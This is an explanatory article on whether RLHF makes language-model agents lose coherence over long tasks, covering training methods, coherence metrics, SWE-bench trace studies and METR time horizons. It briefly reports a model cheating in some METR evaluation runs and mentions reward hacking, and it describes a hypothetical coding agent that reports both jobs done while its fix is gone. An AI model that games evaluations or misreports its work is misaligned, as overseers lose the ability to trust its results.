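# How reinforcement learning from human feedback can make agents lose coherence over long tasks, and what reduces it

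## Agents, traces and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command or a file edit, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task ends. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies that people prefer, and it accounts for much of the style of chat assistants. An agent can answer a single question well and still contradict itself, repeat work or drop its goal over dozens or hundreds of steps. One explanation is that RLHF causes these failures.

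In a hypothetical case, a user asks a coding agent to stop an invoicing program from crashing on empty orders, and then to make the program faster. At step 3 the agent runs the tests and one fails. At step 12 it adds a line that checks for an empty order, and the test passes. For the next 27 steps it looks for slow code and rearranges several files. At step 40 it reopens the invoicing file and deletes the check as clutter. At step 44 it reports that both jobs are done, but the program crashes on empty orders again.

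Each of these steps is a turn, which consists of one response by the model and the reply from a tool or a user. The trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of all 44 turns in the attempt. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tests, keeps the history and determines when the attempt ends.

The failure at step 40 is a loss of coherence. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, defines coherence as the consistency of an agent's actions with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan. It makes sense to add to this picture the facts already established in the trace, because the test run at step 12 had shown that the program needs the check. People who build agents sometimes say informally that an agent "decoheres", meaning that it loses coherence. Each step in such a trace can look reasonable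 on its own, and someone who saw only the file at step 40 might well approve of the deletion.

### Long task, long context, long-term memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that get confused in discussions of this failure. A long task requires many actions in sequence, whichever system attempts it. Long context is a property of the model and refers to how much text it can take in at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system and means that information from one step or session remains available at a later one.

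Any of these can occur without the others. A harness can run a 44-step task in a short context by summarising old turns and discarding the originals. A model with an enormous context has no real long-term memory if nothing carries over between sessions. An assistant that handles only short chats can still have long-term memory if it stores the user's preferences between them.

The separation matters for diagnosis. The harness may have summarised steps 1 to 20 and left out the reason for the check, so that the model no longer had it at step 40. Or the reason may still have been in the context and the model failed to use it. The two traces would look much the same from outside, but only the second would be evidence of a problem with the model's training. Chen and colleagues report as a recurring finding that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish, and that the same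 model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

### How RLHF trains a model

Lambert (2025), in the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. In practice, the method comes at the end of a sequence of training stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. This makes it fluent but gives it no particular tendency to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example replies by raising the probability of each token in them.

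Next, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing replies, $r$ is the score the reward model gives, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

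In the last stage the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher scores. Seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, the language model is called the policy. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the standard objective, which with the prompts written out is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

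Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's replies to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own replies, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

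Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05, the value in Roitman's worked example of a chat model with 70 billion parameters. A striking reply that scores 0.90 with a KL divergence of 6 nets $0.90 - 0.05 \times 6 = 0.60$. A plainer reply that scores 0.70 with a KL divergence of 1 nets 0.65, so training favors the plainer one. If $\beta$ is too low, the policy drifts into reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and if it is too high, the policy barely changes from the SFT model.

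Developers can pursue this objective in several ways. The long-standing method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the reward, and credits each token according to whether the result was better than predicted. It also limits the size of each update.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a reward model or fresh sampling. Under the policy that maximises the objective, each reply's probability is its probability under the reference model times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for $r$ and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives an ordinary loss on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training on this loss makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

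*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of replies to one prompt (64 in that work), subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the basic version, every token in a reply receives that same number as its credit. GRPO accepts rewards from any source, although people often associate it with automatic checking. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used a learned reward model, trained on rule-based judgements of whether answers were correct.

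### One reply or many steps

In the objective above, $x$ is normally one prompt and $y$ is one reply. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward, and then the episode ends. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner makes a series of choices, and each action changes the state in which it makes the next one.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set the two side by side in formal terms. Traditional preference training is a degenerate MDP with a horizon of one: the only state is the prompt, any reply leads straight to the end, and the quantity to maximise is the expected score of that reply. For an agent the quantity is

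$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is a trace of $T$ steps, $s_t$ the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward for it, and $\gamma$ a discount, a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent also sees only part of the state, which makes the process "partially observable". *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a text adventure: the agent enters "go south" and reads that it stands in front of a garden, while the rest of the map stays hidden. The coding agent is in the same position. It sees the files it opens and the test output it asks for, and never the whole repository at once.

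A single reply can also be seen as a long series of choices, since the model picks it token by token, and Roitman describes text generation as an MDP of this kind. But in that MDP, each new state is just the old text plus one token, with no input from outside the model. In the invoicing task, tools returned results dozens of times between steps 12 and 40, and the files changed while the agent worked.

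In the example, the bandit view treats the first 39 steps as a fixed prompt and compares deleting the check at step 40 with leaving it. A judge looking at the tidiness of the code may prefer deletion. The comparison doesn't include the crash that follows, or whether the agent should have rerun the tests at step 20. In the many-step view, the failing test at the end counts against the whole trace, and training requires working out which of the 44 steps lost the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

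In the RLHF objective, $y$ can stand for a whole trace, but common practice has been narrower. When single-turn methods are applied to multi-turn conversations, they treat everything before the last turn as context and train only the final reply, as Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Regressing the Relative Future*. The earlier turns come from a stored dataset, so the policy learns to continue conversations that another model or person conducted, whereas in use it has to continue its own. This difference between the situations the policy meets in training and in use is called covariate shift.

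### Human preferences or automatic checks

The source of the reward is separate from the number of steps. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test, a known answer or a formal proof checker, not from human preference. In *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a model for scientific agent work, a software task counts as solved only when all the checks for the requested fix pass, along with all the regression checks, which confirm that older functions still work. Under that rule, the invoicing agent would get no credit for step 12, because the fix was gone by the end.

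Verifiable rewards are now the usual choice for agents. Roitman calls them the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agentic systems. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) agrees about reasoning models and names GRPO as the de facto algorithm. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), a paper on credit assignment for agents, describes a shift from RLHF in early work to automatically computed rewards in more recent work. These are researchers' summaries of their field, not counts of deployed systems. Such a count would be hard to make because, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers who release a research agent typically don't include a reward specification that others could rerun.

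Preference training is still in use. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) notes that automatic checks need a ground truth, which open-ended work such as judging or generating research ideas lacks. RLHF can be applied to such work, but it requires expensive human annotation. Many models also go through both preference training and training on automatic checks. Lambert describes one example, Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in which preference tuning came before training on verifiable rewards. A coding agent trained last on unit tests may therefore still have habits from earlier training on human comparisons.

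The literature tends to conflate the two distinctions, although all four combinations exist. Zhang and colleagues label their one-step column "preference-based" but allow its score to come from a rule-based checker. *Agent-R1* (2025), which describes a software framework for training agents, is more careful, noting that recipes for both RLHF and verifiable rewards were developed largely around single responses or short stretches of reasoning.

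| | Reward from human preferences | Reward from an automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | Ordinary RLHF and DPO for chat assistants | Training on mathematics problems with known answers |
| Many steps | Whole-conversation RLHF, as in Gao and colleagues | Software repair with tests, as in *Intern-S2-Preview* |

### The charge against RLHF

Gao and colleagues apply a version of the claim that RLHF makes agents lose coherence over long tasks to dialogue. They observe that most language models plan poorly over long conversations, and they say the root cause is that most preference methods treat every task as a single turn. On this reading, models don't learn to account for the effects of their earlier turns because training doesn't include those effects. The solution would be to train over many steps, and human preferences could still be the source of the reward.

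A stronger claim is that preference training does damage, because rewarding replies that people like in isolation reduces some consistency or persistence the model had before. If so, an agent should become less coherent after RLHF, and more of the same training should make it worse still. If RLHF merely leaves something untaught, the agent should be about as coherent afterward as before.

Agents may also lose coherence for a reason unrelated to RLHF. Every agent reads its own past output, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next, whatever reward the model was trained on. Training on verifiable rewards also has problems over long tasks. *Autonomous Research Agents* attributes training runs that collapse or stall to rewards that are sparse and hard to verify for single turns, although a collapsed training run is a different failure from a finished agent that undoes its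 own fix.

It is not yet known which of these accounts is right, or how much each contributes. The cleanest test would train two copies of one base model, only one of them with a preference stage, and run both on the same long tasks in the same harness. Most recent agent experiments instead use a verifiable reward and vary the algorithm or the credit assignment scheme. Their results are evidence about the number of steps and credit assignment, and apply to human feedback only by analogy.

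## How to measure loss of coherence over a long trace

To compare two copies of a model in this way, an experimenter needs a number that falls when an agent loses coherence but not when it merely lacks a skill. A pass rate falls in both cases. The invoicing agent fails when it deletes its own fix at step 40, but it would also have failed if it had never found the bug. Chen and colleagues saw this problem in every research area they surveyed. A single pass/fail check gives less information as tasks get longer, and researchers increasingly score individual steps instead.

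### Accuracy by turn and by length

The easiest measurement is a plot of accuracy against turn number. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines turn accuracy as the fraction of runs in which the model makes the correct update at a given turn, whether or not it began that turn from a correct state. Suppose an agent keeping a stock count has 90 boxes on record when the true figure is 100. Ten more arrive and it writes down 100. The total should be 110, but the turn counts as correct because the agent added the ten boxes correctly. Task accuracy, a stricter measure, is the fraction of runs with no mistakes up to a given turn.

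Task accuracy falls with task length for any agent that makes mistakes, but turn accuracy doesn't have to fall. If turn accuracy stays at 99%, the agent is as good at turn 80 as at turn 1, and it fails long tasks only because it has more chances to make a mistake. If turn accuracy falls over the trace, something about being far into a trace makes the agent worse, which is closer to what people mean by losing coherence.

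Sinha and colleagues summarise the task-accuracy curve in one number, the horizon length, which is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen success rate $s$. A simple model shows how it depends on accuracy at each step. Suppose the agent gets every step right with the same probability $p$, the steps are independent, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of $t$ correct steps in a row is then $p^t$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

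$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

rounded up to a whole step.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 5 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 224 steps |

When $p$ is close to 1, $-\ln p$ is almost equal to the error rate $1-p$, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a single-step benchmark but makes the horizon ten times longer. The horizon also depends on $s$, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% one.

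Real agents break these assumptions, so the formula works best as a baseline. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum exercise, the model Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the model must have done worse on later turns than on the first. The formula can also underestimate success, because a coding agent that reruns its tests may catch an error and repair it.

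Most real tasks have no answer key for each turn. One substitute is to copy the files after every turn and run a fixed set of checks on the copy. In the invoicing task, the test for empty orders would go from failing to passing at step 12 and back to failing at step 40, which shows that the loss happened at step 40. The agent must not see these results, because seeing them would change its behavior.

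A pooled curve can also fall even if no agent gets worse as it goes along. Only long traces reach turn 100, and they come disproportionately from hard tasks, so average accuracy can be lower at turn 100 than at turn 10. The experimenter can avoid this by using tasks of fixed length, or by comparing long and short attempts at the same task.

### Repeated runs and error-incoherence

Repeating a task many times shows whether an agent fails consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's error into bias, a tendency towards the same wrong result, and variance, the scatter of results from run to run. It defines error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. Error-incoherence is 0 if the agent gets the same wrong result every time and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

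One of their tests used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from software projects on GitHub and unit tests check the result. They ran each model 30 times on each of the 500 tasks in its human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified. Let $y_{r,j}$ be 1 if run $r$ passes unit test $j$ and 0 if it fails, and let $\bar y_j$ be the fraction of runs that pass test $j$. For a task with $T$ tests and $R$ runs,

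$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(1-y_{r,j})^2}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}(1-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{RT}\sum_{r,j}(y_{r,j}-\bar y_j)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The two parts add up exactly because the deviations from $\bar y_j$ sum to zero over the runs. Hägele and colleagues calculate a model's error-incoherence by adding up the variance over all tasks and dividing by the total error.

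They applied the same idea to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. There they measured error with KL divergence and drew 30 answers per question, three for each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions and tasks by average length, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On its own, this is weak evidence that length itself causes incoherence, because models spend longer on harder problems.

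To remove the effect of difficulty, they split the attempts at each problem at the median amount of reasoning on GPQA and the median number of actions on SWE-bench, so both halves contained the same problems. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half on both benchmarks, although the two halves scored about equally.

That last detail is essential, because error-incoherence depends on how good the agent is. Take a task with a single pass/fail check and an agent that passes it with probability $q$. The error is $1-q$, the squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. Therefore

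$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{q(1-q)}{1-q} = q.$$

An agent that passes 18 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.6. If training raises that to 27 of 30, error-incoherence rises to 0.9, and the agent appears less coherent because it fails less often. With many checks, error-incoherence is an average of their pass rates, weighted toward the checks that fail most often.

Error-incoherence is informative when accuracy is equal. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, while a second solves each task in half of its runs. Both pass 50% of runs, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5. The median-split result is also a comparison at equal accuracy, so it deserves more weight than a comparison between a weak model and a strong one. In a before-and-after comparison, reporting squared bias and variance separately, along with the pass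 rate, is safer.

The same difficulty affects Hägele and colleagues' findings on model size. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though they call this trend noisy. The larger models were also more accurate on those hard questions. For GPQA and similar tests, they use the KL version of the measure, for which the identity with $q$ does not hold exactly, but it is still hard to say how much of the rise comes from erratic behavior and how much from consistent errors disappearing faster.

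The median split also doesn't show that length causes inconsistency. An agent that gets into trouble at step 10 will often take more steps trying to recover. When Hägele and colleagues increased reasoning through the models' own settings, error-incoherence on GPQA fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that long attempts are partly a symptom of trouble. The harness stopped SWE-bench runs at 250 messages or one hour and scored them as if the agent had changed nothing, which mostly affects the longer half. Each half of a 30-run task also has only about 15 runs, while in the team's own check on GPQA, estimates settled at around 30.

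A bigger difference between error-incoherence and coherence as defined earlier is that error-incoherence compares separate attempts, while coherence concerns consistency within one. If the invoicing agent deleted its fix at step 40 in all 30 runs, its failure would be pure bias and its error-incoherence would be 0. An agent that followed a sensible plan in every run, but a different one each time, could have a high error-incoherence.

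One experiment in the same study shows that inconsistency can grow with length even without training on human preferences. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, only to imitate the steps of a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. The networks then continued from their own outputs for 2,048 steps. The variance share of the error rose over those steps, and larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. The study can't show whether preference training adds to the problem in ordinary language models, because it compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3 only on accuracy.

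### Finding where the trace went wrong

Finding out whether an agent had the right answer and lost it requires reading the trace. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this for coding agents in *Coherence Collapse*, using a procedure called TRAJEVAL. They applied it to 16,758 traces from seven models in three harnesses, on SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified (382 tasks in four programming languages).

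TRAJEVAL compares each trace with the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers accepted. It checks which of the files in that patch the agent opened, which of the functions it read, and which of them it changed. At each stage it computes recall (the share of the reference items that the agent reached) and precision (the share of the agent's items that are in the reference). It classifies each failed trace by the first stage where recall is below one half. Failed traces that clear all three stages form a residual group, in which the agent edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch.

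For the five more capable models, run in the SWE-Agent harness on SWE-bench Verified, this residual group accounted for 65% to 69% of failures, and the agents had usually found the right code. On PolyBench, the group's share for GPT-5 fell from 68% to 31%, and failures to find or read the relevant code became much more common. Whether strong agents fail mainly after reaching the right code therefore depends on the benchmark.

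Kim and colleagues then classified the 914 residual failures of all seven models in SWE-Agent. They labelled 39.7% of these as what they call coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code and then overwrites or repeatedly reworks it. These cases made up 22.6% of all the failures they could analyse in that setting. On PolyBench, coherence collapse accounted for 32.3% of 455 residual failures, ranging from 26.4% for Python to 42.1% for JavaScript.

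The label covers two patterns. In 266 traces, the agent edited the relevant file at least three times without finding the fix. In the other 97, an intermediate edit overlapped heavily with the reference patch, but the final patch was wrong. When the team compared these 97 intermediate edits with the reference line by line, five matched exactly apart from spacing, 25 came close, 66 matched in part and one was different. All five exact matches passed the benchmark's test harness. In those five traces, the agents had solved the tasks and then undid their own solutions, as in the invoicing example. A saved copy would have preserved the work. Across the 97 traces, the median gap between the near-correct edit and the one that spoiled it was six steps.

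Those five traces are the firmest evidence in the study, and they make up about 0.5% of the 914. Adding the 25 near matches raises the share to 3.3%. The much larger share for repeated reworking depends on a rule that counts edits and measures their overlap with the reference. An agent that refined one mistaken idea through four edits could meet that rule without ever contradicting itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme separates coherence collapse from ordinary logic errors only by token overlap, and that they have not established a difference in mechanism. Small changes to the thresholds moved that larger share to between 36% and 56%.

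However, the rule may miss some cases. A second team member labelled 100 traces without seeing the automatic labels and agreed with 90 of them at the coarsest level. In the other ten, the person labelled the trace as coherence collapse and the rule did not.

Coherence collapse made up 21.7% of residual failures in the shortest quarter of traces and 63.7% in the longest. Repeated reworking accounts for almost all of the increase, partly because of how it is defined, since a longer trace has more room for the three edits it requires. The loss of a nearly correct patch showed no correlation with length ($\rho = 0.001$). This is evidence against an overfull context being the main reason agents destroy good work, because such losses should then be more common in longer traces.

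Chen and colleagues cite work showing that a substantial share of SWE-bench's reported solutions reflect weak tests or leakage, where models had seen the answers in training. Leakage matters for the five exact matches because a model that reproduces a reference patch word for word may have remembered it. The model would still have lost a correct solution, but one it may not have worked out. Weak tests, by contrast, lead to undercounting, because they let some muddled traces pass as successes, which are excluded from a study of failures.

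*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) looked for incoherence behind passing results, using 2,614 OpenHands traces from eight models. For the 47 tasks with enough passing traces, it described what a principled solution looks like and used that description to identify "lucky passes", in which an agent reached a passing patch through chaotic trial and error. Together with the destroyed patches, these lucky passes show that a pass rate can misstate coherence in both directions.

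### Public yardsticks

People without traces of their own will probably use published figures, the best known of which come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how long a task each leading model can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

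According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, timed people on the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve to the results. With $t$ as the human time, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a - b\ln t)$$

and it passes through one half at $t = e^{a/b}$, which is the 50% time horizon. The curve reaches 80% at the shorter time $e^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$.

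This measure differs from the similarly named horizon length of Sinha and colleagues, which counts the model's own steps. A job that takes a person ten hours could take an agent 30 turns or 3,000.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the metric, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February 2026, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails to estimate its ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set did little to limit the estimate from above.

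OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a further problem in June 2026. The model cheated in some runs, and its estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored them. The estimate was 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) when METR counted those runs as failures, which is its standard practice; 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it left them out; and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR (2026) considered none of these figures a robust measurement. This ambiguity is serious for the study of coherence because an agent that cheats may be very consistently following a plan other than the one it was given.

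In November 2026 METR extended the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. The updated set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

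Even a precise time horizon would be an indirect measure of coherence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, both of which are close to coherence. But it also lists better reasoning and tool use, and the horizon doesn't separate these factors. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses a limitation that METR had already acknowledged, which is that very few of the original tasks penalize mistakes heavily. Without heavy penalties, an agent that deletes its own fix may have time to notice and write it again, so these tasks will miss lapses that would be harmful in ordinary use.

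The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A training change that doubles a model's time horizon may be a large improvement or a very small one, depending on where the model started.

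People disagree about how far the figures apply outside the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. Real work differs from benchmark tasks in many ways besides the coherence it requires, so his argument is mainly a reason not to use a public time horizon to predict how one's own agent will behave.

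Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, tests long-running consistency more directly. The agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, ordering stock and setting prices, and is scored on the money it makes. Each day starts from the results of earlier decisions, so the agent loses sales if it forgets about an order. The score has no fixed maximum. But a low balance can also result from poor pricing applied consistently, so it's necessary to read the trace to tell whether the agent lost coherence.

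### A before-and-after test

Public benchmarks compare different models in harnesses that someone else chose. To find out whether a particular stage of training changed coherence, an experimenter should run the model from just before and just after that stage on the same tasks. Doing this for preference tuning would directly test whether RLHF reduces coherence, and the same comparison could test a proposed remedy.

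Everything else in the harness should stay fixed, including the tools, the rule for summarising old turns, the turn limit and the sampling settings. If the new model runs with a better summariser, an improvement could come from either. The tasks should include lengths and formats that the model did not meet in training. A model trained on 20-step tasks may have learned when those tasks usually end, which would raise its score on a 20-step test. Chen and colleagues warn that the step-by-step scores developers use in training and evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. A model can then score higher on both while finishing no more tasks, so the final outcome needs a check that played no part in training.

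The number of runs is usually the weak point. To distinguish success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with independent runs on each side, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 60% takes $7.85 \times 0.49 / 0.01$, or about 385, runs per group. Distinguishing 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 per group. Detecting a difference at each of several lengths takes that many runs at each length.

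These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. With $m$ runs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of runs grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, which is 3 for five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5. Measuring variance requires repeated runs, but adding new tasks is more efficient for comparing pass rates.

Pairing, where both models attempt the same tasks, also makes differences easier to detect, because the analysis can ignore tasks on which the models agree and count only those where the outcome changed. Kim and colleagues used pairing to test a harness change that notified GPT-5 when it had opened a file that several other models had also opened. Of 500 tasks, 39 went from failure to success and 24 went the other way, which raised the pass rate from 66% to 69%, but the result was not significant ($p =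 0.08$). They calculated that 500 tasks gave only about an even chance of detecting a three-point improvement. If outcomes changed at the same rate in a larger set, an 80% chance would require around 1,100 paired tasks, compared with more than 3,800 independent runs for each condition without pairing.

Suppose both versions complete 82% of 20-step tasks, which by the horizon formula corresponds to 99% accuracy per step. If that accuracy stayed constant, they would complete about 45% of 80-step tasks. If the old version completes 25% and the new one 40%, training has removed most of the additional loss on long tasks without changing performance on short ones, as an improvement in coherence should. If the new version's success on 20-step tasks had also risen to 90%, its predicted rate at 80 steps would be 66%, and its 40% would be further below that prediction than the old version's 25% was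 below 45%.

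## How errors accumulate in any language-model agent

The 45% prediction for 80-step tasks assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a mistake at every step, whatever happened earlier. Before attributing the decline on long tasks to RLHF, it makes sense to check how much of it a constant error rate explains, and whether other causes that don't involve human feedback explain the rest.

### A constant chance of error

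Yann LeCun presented the best-known version of the argument in a debate at New York University in March 2023, where one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, an answer of $n$ tokens stays acceptable with probability $(1-e)^n$. At $e = 0.001$, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000.

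The conclusion rests on the same assumptions as the horizon formula of Sinha and colleagues: a constant risk, independent errors and no recovery.

The assumption that an agent cannot recover from mistakes matters most, because even a modest ability to recover removes the exponential decline. Suppose an agent goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If it can also get back on track with probability 0.1 per step, its chance of being on track settles at $0.1/(0.1+0.01)$, or 91%, however long the task is.

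How often real agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 traces from software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. Agents that made a mistake still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The figure was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use, where agents worked in a terminal.

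Rahman and colleagues attribute this to failing tests and error messages, which exposed mistakes the software agents had overlooked. The agents themselves were not better at noticing their mistakes, and their own reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases. Across all domains, an agent caught its mistake without a visible failure in only about one run in seven. LeCun's assumption is therefore closer to the truth for an agent that gets little feedback than for one with a good test suite.

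### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the constant-rate model to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured the rate per minute of human working time instead of per token. Forethought's edition of the essay gives the rationale, which is that a task consists of a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. An agent with a 50% time horizon of $h$ then succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability

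$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

so $h$ is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

Ord called the evidence only suggestive and offered the model as a baseline for measuring deviations. METR's figures already deviated from it. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it was four to six times shorter.

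In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^k\}$. The parameter $s$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines how the hazard changes with time. The hazard is the risk of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. It is constant if $k=1$, falls if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. If these estimates describe what happens inside a task, an agent that has not yet failed becomes less likely to fail with each minute, which is the opposite of losing coherence.

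*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this inference doesn't hold. METR's curve compares different tasks, so it mixes changes within a task with differences between tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of all one-hour tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. If the hazard is constant within each kind, the agent will solve the two-hour versions 81% and 1% of the time, for an average of 41%, not the 25% that a half-life of one hour predicts. The pooled curve flattens because the remaining successes come from the easy tasks, even though the agent never gets steadier. In Zhao's simulation, tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties produced a fitted $k$ of 0.53, lower than the estimates that changed Ord's mind.

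Repeated runs help to separate the two. In the same example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of $0.9^2$ and $0.1^2$, or 41%. That equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao proves the general relation

$$P(\text{both runs succeed at length } t) = S\big(2^{1/k}\,t\big)$$

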